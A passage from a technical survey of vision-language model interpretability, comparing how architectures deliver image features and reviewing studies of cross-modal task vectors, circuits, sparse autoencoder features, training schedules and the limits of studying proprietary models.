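For example, Gemma-4 12B suggests values of *N* = 48 and *E* = 12. The midpoint of the 36 remaining layers is then layer 12 + 0.5 × 36 = 30, whereas the midpoint of the full stack is layer 24. This is only a calculation, and no experiment has shown that mechanisms from the middle of LLaVA appear at layer 30 of Gemma.

If we count from the pixels instead, layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5's language model is the 40th of 56 layers, because CLIP adds 24. The same fraction of Gemma's 48 layers is about layer 34. The two methods give different answers because CLIP makes up 43% of LLaVA's total depth, while Gemma uses a quarter of its layers as an encoder.

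The boundary at layer 12 is also approximate. Gemma's audio tokens become sensitive to context gradually, and Inkling-Small's hardly do so at all. This uncertainty is manageable, because an error of two layers in *E* moves the estimated midpoint by only one layer. A bigger problem is that fractions of depth don't match well even between adapter-based models. In Yu and Lee's results, the stage in which the model reaches an answer ends 47% of the way through LLaVA-1.5's language model, but 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL's. The formula can provide a starting point, but the search should cover a wide range of layers on either side.

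## Image features injected between layers

Llama 3.2 Vision supplies the image through cross-attention and, unlike LLaVA and Gemma-4 12B, has no image tokens in its text sequence. Comparing it with LLaVA can't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because the two models also differ in encoder, language model, size and training data. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by training models that deliver the same encoder's features in three ways (*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*).

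### Three ways to deliver the same features

In all three designs, the encoder produces one vector per patch, and a two-layer MLP converts them to the language model's width. *Z* denotes the encoder's output, Ψ the MLP, *T* the text's input vectors, and $h_l$ the vectors in the sequence at layer *l*.

*Input joining* is LLaVA's method. It puts the image vectors and the text into one sequence before the first layer:

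$$h_0 = [\Psi(Z);\,T]$$

After that, the image tokens are ordinary positions. They attend to one another, pass through every MLP and accumulate changes in the residual stream.

*Gated cross-attention* comes from Flamingo, an early large vision-language model. The sequence contains only text, so $h_0 = T$, and new blocks sit between the language model's layers. In these blocks, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out, text position *i* receives a weighted sum of the image vectors $v_j$:

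$$\mathrm{CA}(h_i) = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,W_V\,v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on how well a query from the text matches a key from each image vector. The block adds this sum to the text vector and then applies an MLP of its own:

$$h_l' = h_l + \tanh(\alpha_l)\,\mathrm{CA}(h_l, \Psi_l(Z)), \qquad h_l'' = h_l' + \tanh(\beta_l)\,\mathrm{MLP}(h_l')$$

The gates $\alpha_l$ and $\beta_l$ are learned numbers that start at zero, so at first the language model behaves as if the new blocks were absent.

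*Key-value injection* uses the attention layers that the language model already has. The text supplies the queries, while image and text together supply the keys and values:

$$h_l' = \mathrm{Attn}\bigl(\text{queries } h_l;\ \text{keys and values } [\Psi_l(Z);\,h_l]\bigr)$$

The image vectors never form queries, so they can't read from anything, and they skip the MLPs.

With gated cross-attention and key-value injection, each layer has its own connector $\Psi_l$, which takes the encoder's output as input. The image vectors at layer 10 are therefore not computed from those at layer 9.

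### Benchmark results under one training recipe

Suharitdamrong and colleagues paired the encoder SigLIP2-So400m with five language models: Qwen2.5-Instruct at 0.5B, 3B and 7B, and the text-only Llama-3.2-Instruct at 1B and 3B. They first trained the connectors, and any new cross-attention blocks, on 558,000 captioned images. Then they trained the whole model, including the encoder, on one of two instruction datasets. The LLaVA-NeXT mixture has about 700,000 single-image examples. The LLaVA-OneVision mixture has about 1.6 million examples and adds multi-image and video data, but they trained only the two smaller Qwen models on it.

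Input joining did best overall, with its largest advantage on video and on reading text and charts. Key-value injection came close and sometimes did better. Gated cross-attention worked better with a block at every layer than at every fourth layer, but even then it was far behind. The overall order was the same for both language model families, all sizes and both mixtures.

The designs also responded differently to training data. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues removed the text-heavy examples from the LLaVA-NeXT mixture, input joining got worse on nearly every benchmark, including general ones. The other two designs got worse less consistently and improved on several benchmarks. They suggest that this is because letters and words often span several patches, and only input joining lets image tokens combine information from neighbouring patches.

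Image tokens in that design also pass through the language model's MLPs, which could matter. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, tested this separately in a 2B-parameter model with cross-attention. Passing the image vectors through the MLPs, without letting them attend to one another, raised the average score on documents and charts from 55.7 to 58.1 and on text in photographs from 64.1 to 66.6. The average on general questions fell slightly. At least part of the advantage on text may therefore come from the MLPs.

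Böhle and colleagues' results also suggest that cross-attention need not perform much worse than input joining. They trained both on the same data, and cross-attention scored only about 1.5% lower on average. The gap was mainly on charts (75.9 against 80.0 on ChartQA) and infographics (51.8 against 55.3). Their cross-attention layers ran alongside the existing attention layers and started from copies of those layers' weights, and they trained on about 130 billion tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained their new blocks on much less data, so the wide margin they found may reflect their version of cross-attention more than cross-attention in general.

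Designs trained on the same data can also use different amounts of compute. With 576 image tokens and a 50-token question, input joining compares about 626² ≈ 392,000 pairs of positions per layer (ignoring the causal mask), while key-value injection compares 626 × 50 ≈ 31,000. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained every design for one pass through the data, and they acknowledge that the designs that use less compute might narrow the gap if trained for longer with total compute held equal.

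### What happens to the image vectors

The table shows the results of their five analyses. They applied the filter at several sizes, but the other analyses mostly use the 0.5B Qwen model trained on the LLaVA-NeXT mixture, so it is uncertain how far those results hold in larger models.

| Analysis | Input joining | Key-value injection | Gated cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in image vectors between layers (CKA) | Smooth | Abrupt | Abrupt |
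| Fine spatial variation | High, especially for text-heavy images | Low | Low and erratic |
| Image and text vectors | Merge by the last layers | Stay apart | Stay apart |
| Attention to the image while answering | Depends on the task | Nearly the same as input joining | Not measured |
| Loss on text and charts after filtering | Largest | Much smaller | Almost none |

The first analysis used CKA to compare the pattern of similarities among one image's tokens at different layers. With input joining, the pattern changed gradually, mostly in the later layers. With the other two designs, it changed abruptly from layer to layer, although the text vectors in the same models changed smoothly. This follows quite directly from the architecture, because a residual stream carries each layer's vectors into the next, whereas nothing requires two separate connectors to produce similar outputs.

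The second analysis puts the image tokens back on their grid and measures how quickly their vectors vary across it. Low frequencies are slow changes across the whole picture, and the highest are differences between neighbouring patches. Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared the strength of the highest and lowest frequencies at each layer. With input joining, the share of high frequencies rose through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply at the end. The share was higher for documents and charts than for ordinary photographs at nearly every layer. The other designs had a lower share and showed no such difference between tasks. The paper links high frequencies to texture and edges, but the grid has only one vector per patch, so the measure detects detail within a patch only if it makes that patch's vector differ from its neighbours'.

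In a projection onto the three directions of greatest variation, image and text vectors had merged by the last layers in models with input joining, but stayed apart at every depth in the other designs. Three directions out of hundreds give only a rough picture, but the result agrees with the growing similarity that Serra and colleagues measured in LLaVA. The late appearance of readable words at LLaVA's image tokens probably depends on the same gradual change. With key-value injection or gated cross-attention, a lens applied at layer 25 would read the output of that layer's connector, which the previous 24 layers have not processed.

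The findings of gradual change and convergence with text are therefore specific to models that join image features to the text at the input, even when the models compared share an encoder and a language model. In all three designs, text positions get image content through attention, though this mostly follows from how the models are built. None of the models is natively multimodal, so the study can't show what happens in Chameleon or Gemma-4 12B. In Chameleon, image and text vectors stay apart despite sharing a sequence, so a shared sequence isn't enough to produce convergence.

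### Similar attention, different results

For each generated token, Suharitdamrong and colleagues added up the attention weights on all image vectors and averaged the total over heads. Models with input joining attended to the image mainly in the early layers on general questions, but their attention to it stayed high through the middle and deep layers on text-heavy questions. Models with key-value injection distributed their attention in almost the same way on these and other benchmarks, yet they were clearly worse at reading text.

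A text position receives $\sum_j a_{ij} W_V v_j$ from attention, so two models can have identical weights $a_{ij}$ and still pass on different content if their image vectors $v_j$ differ. The measure also adds up attention over the whole image, so two models could get the same score even if one attends to the printed word and the other to the background. A matching attention map is therefore weak evidence of a matching mechanism, and a matching total is even weaker evidence. If a new model attends to images in the same layers as LLaVA, researchers still have to test what those layers transmit.

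This measure doesn't work for gated cross-attention, because the attention weights there cover only image vectors and so always add up to 1. Suharitdamrong and colleagues looked at the gates instead and argued that these fix the image's contribution regardless of the input. That goes a little too far, because a gate only scales the output of cross-attention, which still changes with the image and the question.

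### Filtering out fine detail

The fifth analysis tests whether the models use the fine spatial variation. It takes the image vectors at a layer, arranged on their grid as $V_l$, and applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ to each dimension separately. It then removes the highest frequencies and transforms the result back:

$$\tilde{V}_l = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(M \odot \mathcal{F}(V_l)\bigr), \qquad M(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2} \le 0.9\,k_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

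Here *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and $k_{\max}$ is the highest frequency that the grid can represent. This definition is ambiguous. The filter removes about 36% of the frequency components if $k_{\max}$ is the highest frequency along one side of the grid, but only about 2% if it is the highest along the diagonal.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues divided the language model's layers into four groups by depth and applied the filter to one group at a time. Input joining lost the most performance at every model size, especially on text and charts when the filter covered either of the two middle groups. Key-value injection lost far less, and gated cross-attention lost almost nothing. Performance on general questions fell little in any design. The researchers interpret these results as causal confirmation that input joining's advantage on text comes from high-frequency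 content.

The evidence is good for models with input joining, because the filter changes only the image vectors and does the most damage on tasks that need fine detail. The comparison between designs is less secure because the filter's effect doesn't last equally long in each. In input joining, later layers receive the filtered vectors, whereas in key-value injection or gated cross-attention the next unfiltered layer gets fresh features from the encoder, so a model could depend on fine detail and still recover. Models with gated cross-attention may also read text badly even without the filter, which would leave them less performance to lose. The comparison would be fairer if the filter were applied to all layers at once, or to the encoder's output before any connector receives it.

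LLaVA and the key-value injection design show nearly the same attention to the image, but they respond differently to edits of image vectors. An edit at one layer of LLaVA carries forward through the residual stream, while the same edit under key-value injection affects only the image information available to the text tokens at that layer.

### Cross-attention in Llama 3.2 Vision

Studies of Llama 3.2 Vision have no matched model for comparison, but they show how cross-attention works in a large model with far more training. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) switched off different sets of cross-attention layers in the 90B version. The model kept 103.5% of its normal score, averaged over seven benchmarks, when only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 were active, and 39.5% when only the others were.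 The paper's scores imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps about 52% of its normal score on the same benchmarks without any image, so Llama's outermost cross-attention layers probably contribute little on their own.

LLaVA-type models also depend most on their middle layers. When Palacios and colleagues let the image tokens skip the first six layers and stopped the text from attending to them there, three such models kept over 90% of the benefit they normally get from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, interventions on five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8. The early drop that Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-13B may be consistent with this. Their wider windows reached layer 8, and they measured the answer's probability, which can fall a long way before the answer changes.

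In Llama's cross-attention layers, attention concentrates on a small part of the image. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* that text tokens in the 11B version attended to the same image features as one another, and that the pattern hardly changed from one cross-attention layer to the next. They therefore selected the features that received the most attention in each head of the first cross-attention layer, and passed only the combined set to the later layers.

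| Features kept (11B model) | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| About half, by attention (47–62%) | 72.1 | 1682.8 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| Half, every second feature | 71.8 | 1627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Half, at random | 67.0 | 1537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

Since the scores barely fell, the model can do these tasks without the features that received little attention. But keeping every second feature, regardless of how much attention it received, worked nearly as well on some tests. Much of the saving may therefore be possible because neighbouring features contain similar information. None of the four benchmarks focuses on documents or charts, where losing detail would probably lower scores more.

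A language model with a stable attention pattern may still not receive all the information in the image encoder's output. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) showed simple scatter plots to the 11B version of Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-14B. They trained linear classifiers to read each data point's coordinates from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers were 100% accurate in all three image encoders. In Llama's language model, accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer, where image information first becomes available, then rose gradually without reaching the encoder's level.

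Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language model and did not recover, but it stayed fairly high in InternVL3's, even though both models use input joining. Input joining alone therefore doesn't determine how much of this information stays easy to read. The study can't isolate the effect of cross-attention, because these two models and Llama also differ in their encoders and training data.

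## Tasks, circuits and features shared between images and text

The position that holds image information and the layers that move it vary with a model's design, but more abstract findings might transfer better. For example, a model could represent the task "name this country's capital" the same way whether it then receives a flag or the country's name. One test of this idea includes an encoder-free model, but the main studies of circuits and features used only models with a separate image encoder.

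### One task vector for text and images

If a prompt contains a few examples such as "Greece: Athens", a language model can continue the pattern for another country. Earlier research on language models found that a single vector near the end of such a prompt, the task vector, encodes what the model should do. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector taken from text also works on pictures:

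1. Give the model five text examples of a task. Record the vector at the punctuation mark after which an answer should follow, at a chosen layer.
2. Give the model a picture, such as a flag, in the same format but with no examples or instructions.
3. Put the recorded vector in the matching position and layer.
4. Count the answer as correct if the first token it generates matches the label.

They used six tasks: a country's capital and currency, an animal's Latin name and the word for its young, and a food's colour and flavour. For each model, they used 30 validation items per task to choose the layer and measured accuracy on 100 others.

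| Source of the task | Query | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | Image | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Vector from text examples | Image | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Vector from image examples | Image | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Vector from text examples | Text | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vector from image examples | Text | – | 0.25 | 0.42 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 are adapter-based. Mantis-Fuyu is an early-fusion model with no encoder, only a linear projection of raw image patches. Luo and colleagues describe the model underneath it, Fuyu, as trained on images and text from scratch. (LLaVA-1.5 has gaps in the table because it can't learn from several example images.)

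Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 0.14 on average, and the models scored almost zero with no examples or vector. The inserted vector therefore gives all three models information about the task. Inserting it also works better than placing the same text examples before the image, so the models can form a usable task vector from text but often fail to apply it to an image unless the vector is inserted.

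LLaVA-1.5 and Mantis-Fuyu have nearly the same accuracy on image queries, but changing the query from text to an image lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.32 and Mantis-Fuyu's only from 0.34 to 0.31. Mantis-Fuyu, which is encoder-free, is weak at these tasks in either modality. Some of LLaVA-1.5's drop may come from failing to recognise a flag or an animal, a step that text queries don't require.

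Cross-modal task vectors are one of the few findings reproduced in an encoder-free model with the same procedure. The result covers only one such model, Mantis-Fuyu, and its average score obscures poor results on some tasks. On words for young animals, the model scored 0.09, below the 0.18 from always giving the most common answer. It scored 0.32 on capitals, where that strategy scores zero.

The best layer for inserting the vector transferred less well. It was near the middle of both adapter-based models but later in Mantis-Fuyu. This shift would be expected if Mantis-Fuyu, which has no separate image encoder, uses its early layers to encode the picture. However, Mantis-Fuyu also has 36 layers, while the others have 32, and was trained differently, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

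Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only language models that LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 started from. These vectors were very similar to those in the finished vision-language models, with average cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. When inserted into image queries, they worked slightly better than the vision-language models' own vectors, scoring 0.37 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.52 for Idefics2. A task representation learned entirely from text can therefore remain usable after multimodal training. Luo and colleagues left Mantis-Fuyu out of this test because it had no corresponding language model.

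A model can share task vectors between images and text even when its image and text tokens stay separate. In a middle layer of Idefics2, the vectors for the example images and example texts formed separate groups, while the task vectors grouped mostly by task. The wide modality gap in Chameleon therefore doesn't rule out shared task vectors. Chameleon is a harder test than Mantis-Fuyu, because it uses discrete image codes and also generates images.

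### Different components for the same task

Two inputs can lead to similar task vectors even if different parts of the model process them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts by identifying circuits, which are small sets of a model's components that are enough to perform a task. They built five tasks in matched image and text versions: counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given position, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model gets either a picture of objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", followed by nearly the same question.

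The components were attention heads and individual MLP neurons, each at a particular position. To estimate how much a component *u* matters, Nikankin and colleagues paired each prompt with another that has a different answer:

$$E(u) \approx \left|\,(a'_u - a_u)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs. Next, they kept the components with the highest estimates, gave all the others their activations from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

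$$F(c) = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{c} - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\varnothing}}$$

The subscripts stand for a model with only circuit *c* intact, with nothing intact, and with everything intact. The circuit was the smallest set of components that scored above 0.8 on held-out prompts. Circuits contained 1% to 20% of the components, and image circuits were usually larger.

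They then compared the image and text circuits for each task. Overlap in the table is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, adjusted so that random circuits score 0% and identical ones 100%. For the exchange, they replaced one part of the text circuit with the matching part of the image circuit, or the reverse, and measured faithfulness again.

| Positions | Average overlap | Faithfulness after the exchange |
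|---|---|---|
| Image or text data | Near 0% | No better than with random components |
| Question | 12% | Still high |
| Last position | 38% | Still high |

At the question and last positions, largely different components do much the same job for images and text. If the components can differ between two versions of a task in one model, there is little reason to expect exact counterparts in a model with another architecture, and their function seems more likely to transfer.

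The exchange at the data positions is a less precise test. Individual words have no matching image patches, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored position and treated an exchanged component as active at every data position. Some of the loss could come from ignoring position, though it is also unsurprising that a component that processes a list of words can't replace one that processes an image.

Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B are all adapter-based models. Nikankin and colleagues describe Gemma-3-12B's language model as trained on images from the start of pretraining, yet it also developed largely separate circuits for images and text. The separation therefore does not depend on a text-only stage of training. It is still unknown whether it depends on a separate encoder.

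### Feeding late image activations back

Most of the models did better on the text version of a task than on the image version. Gemma-3-12B, for example, named the right colour in 76.1% of text prompts but only 46.0% of image prompts. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that image tokens become similar to text tokens too late in the network. At each layer, they compared every image token with the most similar token in the matching text prompt. The similarity rose with depth, often after the model had already moved the relevant image information to the question tokens.

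To make the later representations available sooner, they ran the model once, recorded the image-token activations at a late layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer on a second run. This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on image prompts by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. On 3,000 VQAv2 questions, the gains ranged from 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B to 4.6 for Gemma-3-12B.

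These gains are probably overstated. For a model with 28 layers, the search that Nikankin and colleagues describe covers 13 source layers, 15 destination layers and 3 window sizes, or 585 combinations. They report the best combination for each task and don't mention using separate prompts to choose it. Some of the best layers they list fall outside the ranges they describe, such as source layer 11 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The average gain also depends heavily on one result, 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on the mood of scenes. The other 14 pairs of model and task average about 3.7 points.

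Back-patching also gives image tokens a second pass through some layers, and this extra computation could help whether or not the tokens come to resemble text. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to text prompts, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But all three models already scored above 97% on the text version of the mood task, and two scored 99% on arithmetic, so these text scores had little room to improve.

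The explanation about late similarity also needs qualifying, because Nikankin and colleagues compared images and text only at the same layer. That comparison would miss the resemblance that Krojer and colleagues found between images at early layers and text at later layers.

The recipe may well need changes to work in other designs. Chameleon's ordinary image tokens gradually lose information about the picture's class after layer 10, so their late activations may be less useful. The end-of-image token would be a more sensible target. In Gemma-4 12B, the early layers normally receive almost raw patches, and feeding them late activations might bypass or disrupt the encoding there. Back-patching to a layer after this stage seems more promising, but both suggestions need testing.

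### Text features applied to images

Researchers can compare how a model handles images and text by studying its components or its sparse autoencoder features. Features are useful here because one may represent a concept even when many components contribute to it. If a text-only model's ocean feature also activates when LLaVA processes an image of a dolphin, this would suggest that multimodal training reused the feature.

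In an Alignment Forum post that they label a work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the text activations of Gemma-2B, without retraining, to the image tokens of a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B. The images came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. For two of these classes, the table gives text descriptions of the features that appeared in the most images, with the number of images out of 100 in brackets.

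| Layer | Dolphin | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | A book called *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The features at layer 0 are unrelated to the pictures, while those in the middle layers are often related to them. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar change with depth in a model whose language model was frozen. In the model discussed here, training also changed the language model, but many of the text features still fitted.

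However, a feature with a related description may not represent what the picture shows. At layer 12, 89 of the 100 cloud pictures also activated a feature described as being about cloud computing. This feature may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, or its description may be too narrow.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the feature activations and nearly matched the score of LLaVA's image encoder, a macro F1 of 0.85. This shows that the features preserve information about the classes, but they may not keep their text meanings, because a classifier can use any consistent pattern, including a cooking feature that becomes active for dolphins. Chen and colleagues did not edit the features to test whether LLaVA uses them.

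### Features that change during multimodal training

Stage-wise model diffing tracks how features change during training. It retrains an existing autoencoder on a later version of the model, so each feature in the new autoencoder starts as the feature with the same number in the old one. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to LLaVA-MORE, which joins CLIP to Llama 3.1 8B. It retrains Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for the text-only Llama model, on activations from 50,000 VQAv2 questions.

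| Tokens used for retraining | Starting point | Average share of variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.5% |
| Image | Llama Scope | 3.7% |
| Both | Llama Scope | 3.2% |
| Both | Random | 5.0% |

The autoencoders for text tokens also kept nearly the same feature directions after retraining. Those for image tokens changed direction a lot in the early layers and much less in later ones. Text features therefore fit LLaVA-MORE's text tokens well but fit its image tokens poorly in the early layers. The amount of retraining could explain part of the difference, since the text-only version used 3.2 million tokens and the image-only version used 28.4 million.

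For this reason, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for changed features at text positions only. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions and kept features whose similarity was in the lowest quarter and that were active on questions with images. About 5% of features met both criteria. The paper describes these as preferring visual input, but the second criterion requires only some activity at text positions when an image is present and does not compare this with activity when there is no image.

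The researchers then searched this group for features involved in spatial relations. To test whether the model uses such a feature, they removed its direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from the vector *y* at every text position:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top}v)\,v$$

Removing any one of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on questions about the matching relation by 8 to 16 points. A feature for "above" in layer 7 had the largest effect. Accuracy on general yes-or-no questions fell by less than one point, and removing random features from the same layers changed little. This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but the random features are a weak control. Each test set consisted of the examples that most activated the feature being tested, and a random feature may not have been active on those examples at all.

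*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also starts from a language model's autoencoders and uses only the text-token version to compare models. Both studies can therefore show how images change what happens at text positions, but they reveal much less about the image tokens.

### Features without a text-only ancestor

The methods of Chen and colleagues and Naghashyar and colleagues both require the text-only model that the multimodal one was built from. Chen and colleagues use it as a source of features with known text meanings. Naghashyar and colleagues compare it with the multimodal model, using its autoencoder to keep the feature numbers aligned. A natively multimodal model never had a text-only version, so neither method can be applied to it without changes.

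Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, avoided this requirement by training new autoencoders on the activations of LLaVA-NeXT-7B itself, even though that model has a text-only ancestor (Vicuna-7B). They trained on 1.5 billion tokens, with image and text tokens mixed, from the captioned images in ShareGPT4V. Human raters described what activated a sample of features from five layers between 8 and 24, first in images and in text separately, and called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features increased with depth.

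The same procedure would work on Chameleon or Gemma-4 12B. It would show which features images and text share, though not which of them came from text. The result isn't obvious even for Chameleon, where the cosine similarity between image and text vectors stays below 0.10. Suppose that an image vector and a text vector of equal length have one component in common and are otherwise at right angles. If the common component has 30% of their length, then

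$$\cos(h_{\text{image}}, h_{\text{text}}) = 0.3^2 = 0.09$$

An autoencoder might pick up such a component as a shared feature despite the wide gap between the modalities.

A feature that appears in both modalities may still work poorly for editing image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues used directions built from image activations to steer all of LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens from one class of picture towards another, which changed the model's descriptions. Steering an image of a farm with hay bales towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic scene. Directions built from the output vocabulary or from activations on text worked no better than random ones. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that image tokens come to resemble text in later layers, where the model no longer uses them to describe the picture. Erasing all the image tokens after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of its descriptions.

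Luo and colleagues successfully used vectors from text on image queries, which seems to conflict with this finding. But they inserted the vectors at a text position, where the answer forms, while Rajaram and colleagues edited the image tokens. The exchangeable circuits also lie at text positions. So in adapter-based models, images and text seem to share more at the positions that process the question and answer than at the image tokens.

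Chameleon may not follow this pattern. Wu and colleagues successfully edited colours in Chameleon using directions from the output vocabulary, which failed in LLaVA-NeXT. However, they tested four colours rather than ImageNet classes. Running both tests on both models would show whether the difference lies in the architecture or the task.

### Joint and staged training

Comparing models that differ only in the timing of their image training can test whether a text-only stage determines how much images and text share. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained five such models for *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026). The models had the same architecture and were first trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text. All five then went through the same mixed stage of 200 billion tokens of text and images.

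The longer the text-only stage, the smaller the outputs of the MLPs reserved for image tokens, both during and after training. The vectors for the tokens that mark the start and end of an image were also smaller, and text tokens attended less to the image. In a separate comparison with a fixed total of one trillion tokens, models that were given images earlier in training generally did better on visual tasks.

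This is strong evidence that training history can change how a model uses images internally even when the architecture stays the same. It does not show whether images and text share features, since an MLP's output, for example, can become smaller without changing which concepts it represents. Training autoencoders on these five models could test this directly.

The study's closest evidence on sharing is behavioural. The researchers removed a concept, such as the colour yellow, from the examples that taught a model either to answer questions about images or to generate them, but left it in the other set. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Spatial relations, size and number transferred to some extent from question answering to generation, but there was little transfer the other way.

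A model may have a shared representation even when what it learns from generating images does not carry over to answering questions. After further training that included the missing colour or shape, models that had already learned to generate it were quicker to learn to answer questions about it than models that had never seen it. The models that could generate it may have had a useful visual feature that was not yet connected to the answers.

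The study also found that some separation between modalities can be useful. When training combined text with plain single-colour images, sharing all the transformer's weights raised language perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.272 compared with text alone. Using separate MLPs for images and text lowered it by 0.211, but separating attention as well lowered it by only 0.045. With ordinary photographs, perplexity rose by 0.075 even with separate MLPs. Separate MLPs also limit what a circuit comparison could find, because image and text tokens cannot share MLP neurons even if they produce similar features.

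## What can be known about proprietary frontier models

All of the mechanisms described so far were found in models whose weights the researchers could access. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they have to rely on what the developers publish, how the models answer, and comparisons with open models.

### Disclosure and inference

Users of a proprietary model can observe at most one of the five design choices that separate LLaVA from Chameleon. They can see whether a product returns images, but a second model may be generating them.

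Developers' general statements also leave much of the architecture unclear. Google described the first Gemini models in 2023 as multimodal from the beginning of training, with visual encoding inspired by Flamingo and other in-house models. OpenAI described GPT-4o in 2024 as one network trained end to end on text, images and audio. Both descriptions could fit a model with a separate encoder, because an encoder trained along with the rest is part of the same network. Newer models have since replaced the ones described, and a developer can change the design between generations without changing the name.

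A developer's open models are weak evidence of how its closed models are designed. Google DeepMind calls all its Gemma 4 models "natively multimodal", with or without an encoder, so we couldn't infer Gemini's design from its developer or from that label. The number of tokens a provider charges for an image doesn't help identify the design either, because in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, the models with and without an encoder both use one image token per 32 × 32 pixels.

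Anthropic has published much research on its models' internals but withholds details that would help compare them with other models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) omits the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on certain plots, citing safety and competition. For a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model, it is safest to treat the image front end and training history as unknown unless the documentation for that exact version describes them.

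### What an API leaves out

An API lets a program send text and images to a model and receive its output, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens. Activation patching and attention knockout change values inside the model while it runs, which an ordinary API does not allow. A user can change the input, but then all the activations that depend on it change together, so the user can't tell which position or layer caused the output to change.

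Changing the input is still worth doing. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) proposes replacing one modality with a neutral reference, such as an all-zero input, and measuring how the explanation for the other modality changes. A simpler version compares the model's answers with and without the image. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* with GLM-5.2, an open language model to which they had added vision. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about images from many academic subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing, so it could get most of its score from the text alone.

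The same comparison can show which tasks images make easier or harder. On accounting questions from the related MMMU benchmark, images raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%. On art questions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%. On a task that involved comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, images lowered accuracy by 14.1 points.

Users of an API can also add noise to a picture, shuffle its blocks, or put the question before the picture instead of after it. A large effect of order would hint that the image tokens use information from the question, but the provider may rearrange the input before it reaches the model, and order can also affect how the text tokens process the question.

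None of these tests shows how information travels through a model. Removing the image would give much the same result for LLaVA and Chameleon, although knockout experiments show that information takes different routes in the two models.

Agarwal argues that the cost of mechanistic tools also restricts work on frontier models to industrial laboratories. Access to the weights seems to be a bigger constraint than cost. Lee and colleagues at Base Labs could analyze a model with 743 billion parameters because its weights were available to them, and they report about 5,900 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including training and this analysis.

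### What Anthropic has published from inside Claude

Anthropic's best-known result on images is now more than two years old. Templeton and colleagues used only text to train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge but also responded to photographs of it. Features for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions also responded to relevant images.

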